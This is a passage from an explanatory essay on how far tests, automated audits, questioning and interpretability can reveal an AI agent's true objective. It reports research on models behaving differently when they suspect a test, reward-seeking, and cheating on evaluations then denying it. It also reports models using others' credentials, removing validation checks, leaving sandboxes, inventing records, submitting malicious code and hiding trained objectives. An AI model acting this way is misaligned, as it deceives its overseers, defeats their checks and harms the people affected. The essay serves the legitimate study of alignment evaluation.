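The results so far assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anybody is studying it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) also drops this assumption in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, and asks whether a finite set of behavioural tests can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend outside the tests as well as in them. A hypothesis here is a full description of how the agent would act after any history of inputs and actions. The tests can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of results.

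The theorem has three premises.

In any real test, the evaluator observes the agent in a finite set of histories. Even a million test purchases are a tiny part of what the agent could encounter.

**Conditional behaviour.** One possibility is that the agent acts on a signal correlated with being in a test, such as wording common in test prompts or an unusually tidy supplier's catalogue. It can do this without recognising that it is being tested. Models can learn this behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, and Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to do something similar.

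At least two hypotheses about an agent's objective predict the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour in some situation outside the tests. For example, the purchasing agent's objective could be to compare suppliers properly, or to do so only when the purchase looks like a test.

These premises imply that no test of this kind can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of any test history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the agent's responses, averaged over the signals the agent might receive. The evaluator's inputs do not depend on which hypothesis is true, and by the third premise, neither do the agent's responses. Every possible set of results therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no analysis of the results can do better than guessing.

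The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from the third premise, because tests cannot separate two hypotheses that agree throughout those tests. The proof does not need the second premise, since the hypotheses could agree in the tests for some unrelated reason. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and says that it does not make behavioural tests uninformative.

Evaluation awareness matters because it can make random sampling, the usual remedy, unreliable. Suppose the company checks 1,000 randomly chosen purchases from the agent's real work and finds no breach. If the agent treats sampled purchases like any others, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all its purchases contain a breach, since a higher rate would have produced at least one in the sample more than 95% of the time. The company has then learned a lot about the agent's conduct,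 though it hasn't identified the agent's objective. But if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the sample no longer represents the other purchases, and a larger sample of the same kind doesn't help.

Santos-Grueiro also bounds how differently an agent can behave in tests and in real use, based on how much the agent can learn about which of the two it is in. If I is that amount of information, where 0 means the agent learns nothing and 0.69 means it is certain, the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I).

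Suppose the agent gets a clue that is right 60% of the time. The information is then about 0.02, and √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, so its breach rates in tests and in real use can differ by at most 20 percentage points. An agent that breached the rule whenever the clue pointed to real use would reach that limit, with breaches in 60% of real cases and 40% of tests, and the company would catch it at once. With a perfect clue, the bound exceeds 1, so the agent could follow the rule in every test and break it in every real case. Making tests harder to recognise therefore reduces the ambiguity by a measurable amount, but cannot remove it completely.

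The paper illustrates the problem with a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third also prefers short routes, and treats missing guardrails as a sign that it can take a risky short cut. All three pass every test, but the second is fragile and the third acts on a different objective, so the developer would want to fix them in different ways.

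The theorem rules out knowing in advance, from tests alone, that the agent will not order from the first supplier on the list while the manager is on leave. It does not extend to what the agent has already done in use. If the agent places such an order, the log will contain it.

### Why people can read one another's goals

People infer one another's goals all the time, from much less data than an agent's log contains. Someone who sees a colleague run towards a departing bus assumes the colleague wants to catch it, without considering that the colleague might want to miss it and be choosing the wrong actions for that goal.

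We can infer what other people want from their behaviour, sometimes from a single glance, because people share a great deal. We assume that others get tired, want roughly what we would want in their place and make the kinds of mistake we make. Armstrong and Mindermann say that observation cannot supply these assumptions.

Some of this should carry over to language models, which learned from human writing. But their abilities are uneven in ways that ours are not, and an agent that finds a subtle fault in a contract may overlook a plain sentence in an email. An auditor who assumes human patterns of error will sometimes mistake a slip for a deliberate act, and vice versa. Even among people, inferring aims from behaviour is least reliable when somebody has a reason to conceal them, which is why employers guard against embezzlement by requiring two signatures rather than by judging character.

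### Choosing what to observe

An auditor can create a situation that tests the agent's objective instead of waiting for one to arise. The company could send the agent a request while the manager is on leave and see which quote it orders. One such purchase would distinguish the loyal agent from the score-seeking agent in the table, which ordinary purchases could not do, however many there were.

Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the observer can rearrange the environment at will, so that any action can lead to any state, a small number of experiments recovers the agent's reward function as fully as behaviour can reveal it. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Similarly, in a guessing game where each question halves the remaining range, ten questions reduce it about a thousandfold.

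This is a strong reply to Ng and Russell, whose result concerns a single fixed environment, but it is weaker against the other results. Amin and Singh assume that the agent chooses optimally, so an auditor still has to know how competent it is. They also assume that the agent's reward stays the same from one experiment to the next, which fails if the agent recognises an experiment and acts accordingly. A real agent also has too many states for an auditor to work through, because a state includes everything in the agent's context that might affect what it does. The auditor has to guess which differences matter. A statement that nobody will score the work is an obvious candidate, but there may be others no one has thought of.

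### Measuring how much ambiguity remains

Even if an auditor can't eliminate the ambiguity, it would be useful to know how large it is. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating this and tests it on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

They trained each model to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave each model's original and trained versions the same prompts and collected pairs of continuations, each about 20 tokens long. The auditor had to infer from these pairs what the training had rewarded.

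The method represents each text as a list of numbers taken from the language model and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. It also assumes the trained model's text in each pair usually has the higher reward, with a probability that depends on the difference between the two rewards. With the simplest scaling, a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The method keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights, called the posterior, rather than looking for the single best set. A wide posterior means many different rewards still fit the data. The auditor adds the pairs in five rounds and measures how much the posterior narrows.

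For the model Llama-3.2-1B, the measure of width fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five, while the inferred reward's accuracy in picking out the trained model's text hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. Accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the difference. When Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to train a fresh model, the reward from the first round led it to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but useless. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did.

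The fall from −196 to −897 is smaller than it sounds, because the measure is the logarithm of a product with one factor for each weight. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the method used all of them, a fall of 701 means the variance of a typical weight shrank by about 29%. Exact Bayesian calculation gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both versions saw the same pairs, the narrowing came from the method's approximations and not from evidence.

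The more useful result for an auditor may be that the method flags unfamiliar text. Its uncertainty about the reward rose with the distance between a text and the data it had learned from (a correlation of 0.989). Bou and colleagues also planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts. Given two texts, one from a prompt with keywords and one from a prompt without, the uncertainty measure would identify the one from the prompt with keywords 86–88% of the time. A toxicity score would do so 55–58% of the time, barely better than chance. This is relevant to harmful ambiguity because an auditor can use the uncertainty measure to see where not to rely on the inferred objective.

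But a narrow posterior shows only that few rewards of the assumed kind fit the data, not that the true objective is of that kind. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum is restrictive for complex behaviour. They could check their answer because they had chosen the objective themselves, but the company has no known objective against which to check its purchasing agent. The method also assumes that the texts reflect the model's true objective. If a model behaved well only when it detected an audit, the posterior would narrow around the objective it displayed there. A warning based on distance might not help either, since a purchase in a week when the manager is away can look almost the same as any other.

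### Knowledge of training as a prior

A developer can use its knowledge of how it trained the agent to judge some objectives more plausible than others before anyone looks at a log. This is the most promising way around the formal results, because none of them implies that all the objectives consistent with the agent's behaviour are equally likely.

Researchers are trying to quantify such expectations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the pressures in training that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers hope to replace qualitative arguments about what training produces with testable claims.

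*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In a toy model, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits that tended to accompany quality also became more common, and those that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. So a developer cannot infer an agent's traits from the reward function alone. It also needs to know what the model was like before training and which traits happened to accompany good scores.

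The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that combines how common a behaviour is at the start of training with how much reward it earns. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and has a constant reward advantage, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to π(1 − π). Common behaviours therefore spread much faster than rare ones. A behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%. The report found that starting frequency and reward together predicted the effect of training better than starting frequency alone. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar pattern, in which behaviours that are already common gain the most.

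Knowing how a model was trained can help predict what it will do in new situations. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes an experiment in which researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained two identical models on exactly the same preferences among cheeses. Beforehand, one model had been given documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values, and the other had been given documents that explained them by affordability. The first model went on to favour pro-American policy positions, and the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. This is harmful ambiguity in real models. Nobody could have predicted the difference from the cheese data alone, but someone who had seen the documents could have made a good guess.

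Arguments from training give some reason to expect reward-seeking, but they do not point to a single objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that training on outcomes favours reward-seeking because tracking the grader increases reward under almost any reward function. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind this prediction support a family of similar motivations. An agent might care about its score, about having its behaviour reinforced, or about being the version its developer releases. These motivations would produce much the same behaviour in training but could lead to different behaviour afterwards.

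Suppose that, on the evidence of its training, the purchasing agent is three times as likely to be score-seeking as loyal. The auditor then reads a year of purchases from scored weeks, which are equally probable under both hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds remain 3 × 1 = 3 to 1, so the auditor's belief about the agent's loyalty still rests entirely on the theory of training. That may be good enough for a developer deciding what to fix, but to verify the objective, a court or an insurer would have to accept the theory and see the training records, which only the developer has.

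### Whether there is an objective to find

All of this assumes that the agent has an objective. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the underlying assumption that every goal amounts to maximising some reward. If that assumption is false, inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function that may not exist.

An experiment on a language model gives some reason to doubt that behaviour alone settles the objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic last August trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks. But it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. One could say either that the model always wants a good grade when one is on offer, or that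 it has two sets of habits and a visible grader switches it between them.

Dennett ties goals to prediction, so in his view there need not be a deeper fact that decides between competing descriptions of an agent's goals. Similarly, when Redwood Research describes models as having motivations, it uses the word to model the agent's inputs and outputs, without implying that a corresponding mechanism exists inside. On this view, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed can be used to compare the descriptions.

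Suppose the purchasing agent orders the best quote in every scored week and the first quote on the list in every unscored week, and there are equal numbers of both. The candidate goal "the company's interest" predicts half the choices correctly, which is no better than guessing, so the agent's goal-directedness towards it is 0. The candidate goal "a good score, and otherwise the least effort" predicts every choice, so the agent's goal-directedness towards it is 0.69, the maximum.

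So the objection succeeds against half of the problem, the case where two descriptions predict the same conduct in every possible situation. A follower of Dennett can say that there is nothing further to discover in that case, and an auditor loses nothing by agreeing. But "loyal" and "score-seeking" predict different purchases in Unscored, and which prediction is right is a fact about the agent, whether or not it contains anything that deserves to be called a goal. Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not depend on goals either, since its hypotheses are only descriptions of how an agent would act.

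Models may have real internal goals, as some believe, and if they do, looking inside the model might reveal what behaviour does not. Arghal and colleagues' agent, which tends to go for useless keys, would be a natural case to examine. But the company can make progress without settling the question if it replaces the loyalty rule about what the agent wants with one that requires the agent to take the same care over a purchase whether or not anybody will score it. To check that rule, the company has to observe the agent in both conditions without letting it work out which one it is in.

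## What behavioural tests can show about objectives

In a discriminating test, the tester puts the agent in a situation where two candidate objectives call for different actions and observes which action it chooses. An example is a purchase that the agent makes while its manager is on leave and that nobody will score.

### A test for the purchasing agent

To run the test, the company tells the agent that nobody will score this week's notes, then sends it a request for which the supplier search returns three quotes, with the best one last. A loyal agent should order from the last quote, while a score-seeking agent should order from the first.

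Either agent could sometimes choose as the other would, so one purchase doesn't show which kind it is. Suppose a loyal agent chooses the best quote 95% of the time and a score-seeking agent does so 20% of the time. The loyal agent is then 4.75 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.20) to choose the best quote. If an auditor began with odds of 3 to 1 that the agent was score-seeking, those odds would fall to about 0.6 to 1 after one such choice and about 1 to 36 after three.

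This works only if the company designs the test carefully. If the best quote came first, both agents would order it. If the quotes differed in some technical detail, a loyal agent might misread it and choose badly. The company can shuffle the quotes and send similar requests in scored weeks for comparison. An agent that orders the best quote 80% of the time in both conditions is a mediocre buyer but shows no sign of score-seeking. One that orders it 95% of the time in scored weeks and 60% in unscored weeks is taking less care when it isn't being scored.

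A test can also distinguish only between objectives that its designers thought to compare. Any of the similar motives that Redwood Research describes could go unnoticed. For example, an agent that wanted to stay in service might buy carefully even in an unscored week, because a bad purchase could be discovered later. The company would then mistakenly conclude that the agent was loyal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

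Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one example that used only a prompt, the user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

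Tests like this go wrong when the model believes the grader's stated preference is a trap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study, describes a model that sided with users against the grader because it had concluded that graders would reward it for doing so. A tester who looked only at the choice would have counted that model as loyal.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbook pages, that treated an invented claim about the grader as fact. They then trained o3 further on these documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning.

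Implanting a single belief would not have been enough. A model that learns that the grader prefers one coding style may adopt it to please the grader, or it may infer that users probably like that style too. So the researchers set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a style and users prefer its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then compared how often the two copies used the style:

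grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

The gap would be 0 for a model that ignored both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader, and −100 for one that always followed users.

The styles were matters of taste in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader and users, the parties were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how any model had behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

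To check the method on models with known loyalties, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap pointed to the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over users even for the copy trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that copy's weak training, not to the measurement. They may be right, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model could not tell which was at fault.

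The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies of o3 saved at different points in a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Each checkpoint had 36 retrained versions, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth in the grader's gap was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

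The largest effect appeared in a test of honesty. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, out of about 300 in each case.

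| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

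They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style, the average gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, which seemed to Redwood to have absorbed the training less deeply, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, and they expect this tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. They don't claim to have measured the tendency in a finished product, since the checkpoints had no safety training and came from a single run. The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A model would produce the same result whether it wanted approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified. A gap near zero would be hard to interpret too, because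 the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The extra training also creates a new model, so the findings apply to the original only if that training changed only the intended beliefs.

Even with these limits, the experiment comes much closer to measuring an objective than passive observation does, because the researchers changed a belief and kept the task the same. The purchasing company would need to be able to retrain the model to run it, but the model's developer could train two copies. One would learn that reviewers reward persuasive notes while the company wants frank ones, and the other would learn the reverse. The auditor would then compare how often each copy admitted to ordering the wrong rotor.

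### Using one model to test another

People can think of only so many test situations, so developers now have models build them. In an automated audit, an auditor model sets up a scenario for a target model, observes the response, then adjusts the scenario and tries again. An auditor of the purchasing agent might begin with a scenario in which the manager is on leave. If the agent bought well, the auditor might add a tight deadline, and then a supplier that offers to conceal a late delivery.

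OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that the company's auditor agents caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing validation checks that blocked them. The agents also caught models trying to leave a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

These findings describe actions, and several objectives could explain each action. A model might invent records to satisfy a user who seems to want a complete file, or to pass a grader that might check for one. An auditor model can vary the user's wishes and the grader's criteria separately to test which one affects the behaviour. It can repeat this hundreds of times, which would be tedious for a person.

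Audit findings cannot be used as failure rates, because auditors look for failures. A single invented record after thousands of attempts shows that the behaviour is possible but is weak evidence of how often users will encounter it. OpenAI turns the findings it confirms into fixed tests, which it can use to compare models.

### What a clean result is worth

Tests often find nothing wrong. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In other tests, AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7.

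The value of a clean result depends partly on the number of tests. If an agent passes n independent tests in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. An agent that fails each test with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n, and the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

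| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

A developer who has run 3,000 tests without a failure therefore cannot rule out 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower that bound to one failure, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of uses.

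Real tests usually provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. A set of 3,000 may consist of 100 scenarios that the developer ran 30 times each. If the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, the set counts as only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3%. Refusals also reduce the number of useful tests, because a run in which the model declines the work cannot show whether the model would have sabotaged it. In the study by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety-related work.

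The tests provide no upper bound on failures in conditions they never sampled. Suppose 1% of the 10 million uses occur while a manager is on leave, and none of the 3,000 tests do. The tests support an upper bound of about 9,900 failures in the other 99% of uses, but the agent could also fail in all 100,000 uses that occur during the manager's leave. Conditions mattered in AISI's sabotage tests. AISI reports that Mythos Preview did not attempt sabotage spontaneously, but continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6.

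The 3/n bound also applies to the agent's conduct, not its objective. The company would learn more about that objective from 30 unscored purchases than from 3,000 scored ones, even though 30 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of 10%.

### When the model suspects a test

The main threat to the validity of these tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. The 3/n bound depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use.

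Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

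This does not mean that Mythos 5.2 put on an act in 96% of cases. Awareness distorts a result only if the model considers that it may be in a test, thinks this likely enough to matter, forms a view of what the tester wants, and then acts differently because of it. And if a model suspected a test just as often in real use, that suspicion could not explain a difference between its behaviour there and in tests.

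Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. A model that wanted to look good in tests would therefore have had many chances to behave better in them. Yet all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

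The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain part of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. A model that tries to satisfy whatever test it thinks it is in would be expected to behave this way. But the guess may not have caused the difference, since a clearer warning could make both a correct guess and a good response more likely. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

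Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether the model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal computations reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored the result. In 43% of transcripts, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the size of the effect on behaviour, or even its direction. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether to adjust the audit's other results up or down.

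An agent's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from good behaviour more than the evidence from bad behaviour. During AISI's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, targeting real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was simulated again, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that decides on poor grounds that its targets are simulated can do the same when they are real.

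### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers have tried to make their scenarios more realistic. AISI developed a tool that simulates realistic working environments, building on Petri, an open-source program for testing alignment. Even so, in its sabotage tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they suspected a test. OpenAI finds that newer models are better at detecting synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so existing test environments may not seem realistic to them.

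OpenAI also replays real work. It removes identifying details from past conversations and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded calls. The task is real, but the agent may make a call that nobody made in the original session. The simulated response may then not fit the rest of the files, and a capable agent can notice the mismatch.

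Observing an agent in real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios but creates others. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and models are difficult to compare because users and tasks change from month to month. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the developer from seeing what the model would have done next.

Retraining a model on invented documents is a partial remedy, because the tester does not have to state the grader's preferences in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues suggest using it to measure other traits that evaluation awareness would obscure. They are unsure how long it will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that testers had planted its beliefs and suppress the revealing behaviour.

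The purchasing company has an easier option, because it can safely create the condition it cares about. It could stop scoring a random half of the notes, tell the agent truthfully which half, and have somebody compare the quality of all the purchases at the end of the year without changing any scores. The agent would have no invented supplier or simulated bank to notice. With 200 purchases in each half, a drop in orders for the best quote from 90% to 70% would be about five times its standard error, far too large to put down to chance. The agent might correctly suspect that somebody would look at the unscored purchases, but if it cared only about its score, it would gain nothing by taking extra care with them. An agent that cared about staying in service might still buy carefully in both halves. Using this method to find out whether an agent would steal if it had a real chance would mean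 risking the money.

### Asking the agent

Asking the agent what it is trying to achieve would be far easier. A study AISI published in July 2026 gives some idea of how reliable the answer would be, although it examined the simpler question of whether models admit to breaking rules.

The models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, by hacking into a simulated computer system within stated rules. AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if it fell outside the task's scope or broke the rules. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each. All five attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1%,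 or 67 runs, for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests to AISI that training details matter a good deal. The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor AISI used to find cheating may have missed some.

One of AISI's cybersecurity tests accidentally distinguished between two objectives: solving the task by any means and solving it within the rules. AISI had misconfigured the task, which made it impossible to solve. A model with the second objective would have had to report failure. Instead, the model wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. In that run at least, the model put getting the flag ahead of staying within the rules.

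The models did not reliably mention the cheating when AISI asked whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as permitted. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding, and it does not assume the models meant to deceive.

Questions about an agent's objective are harder to check than questions about its actions. AISI could compare each answer about actions with a transcript of what the model had done, but no equivalent record exists for checking the purchasing agent's claim that it serves the company's interest. A loyal agent would make that claim truthfully, but a score-seeking agent would also make it because reviewers like to hear it. An admission of score-seeking would be more informative, since a loyal agent would have little reason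 to make one.

Direct questions are more useful for finding out what an agent understands. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This makes it harder to argue that the model did not understand the consequences. The company could likewise show its agent the supplier's email and ask which rotor had arrived. A correct answer would make an innocent misreading less likely, though it would not prove that the agent had hidden the mistake from its manager.

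## What inspection of a model's internals can show

An agent's developer can question it and can also examine the computation that produces its answers. Methods for understanding that computation are called interpretability. If the purchasing company rents its model over the internet, it can't use these methods itself, because the numbers in the computation stay on the developer's machines. It would have to rely on the developer or switch to a model that anyone can download.

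### What the methods take in and put out

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation depends on everything earlier in the text, so it can carry information that the agent never writes down, such as the fact that a manager will score the note.

| Method | Takes in | Puts out | What it could show about an objective |
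|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation | The probability of something the researcher chose in advance | Whether the agent registers that its work will be scored |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active "features" | Which concepts are active when the agent behaves oddly |
| Steering | An activation and a vector to add to it | Changed behaviour | Whether a representation influences what the agent does |
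| Activation oracle | An activation and a question | An answer in words | What the agent is after, if the answer is right |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A description in words | Signs of a motive that nobody thought to ask about |

A probe is usually a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from cases where they know the answer, such as scored and unscored weeks, and find the weights that best separate the two. Suppose each activation had only three numbers, the weights were 0.8, −0.5 and 1, and the agent's activation was (2, −1, 0.5). The sum is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.6, and the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−2.6) converts this to a 93% probability that the agent is in a scored week.

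To steer the agent, researchers add a vector to its activations, or subtract one, while it runs. They often compute the vector as the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Subtracting (1, −1, 1) from the activation above gives (1, 0, −0.5) and lowers the probe's reading to 57%. That drop follows from the arithmetic alone, but if the agent also took less care over its purchases, it would mean the information about scoring had been influencing its choices.

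Probes find only what researchers already have examples of. Reading the numbers in an activation individually reveals little, because a model stores more concepts than an activation has numbers and spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is most active. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may have a billion concepts or more.

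Newer methods use a language model to put activations into words. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because they may recover the text the other model was reading and guess the answer from that.

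A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in words without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They score the pair by how much of the variation in activations the rebuilt versions capture. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, 1 is perfect, and their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

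This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so they couldn't measure how often descriptions are wrong about the model's internal reasoning.

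### The 2025 auditing game

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model.

The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, the AI graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about the biases by training it on documents that presented them as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, along with new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. Nothing connected these behaviours except the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing reward models' approval. This is very close to the score-seeking that worries the purchasing company.

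At that stage the model readily admitted what it was doing. So the researchers also trained it never to give the reason, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and to a sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

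The teams collected odd answers and asked the model to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad and let the model continue it. The continuation sometimes included a reminder not to mention reward models.

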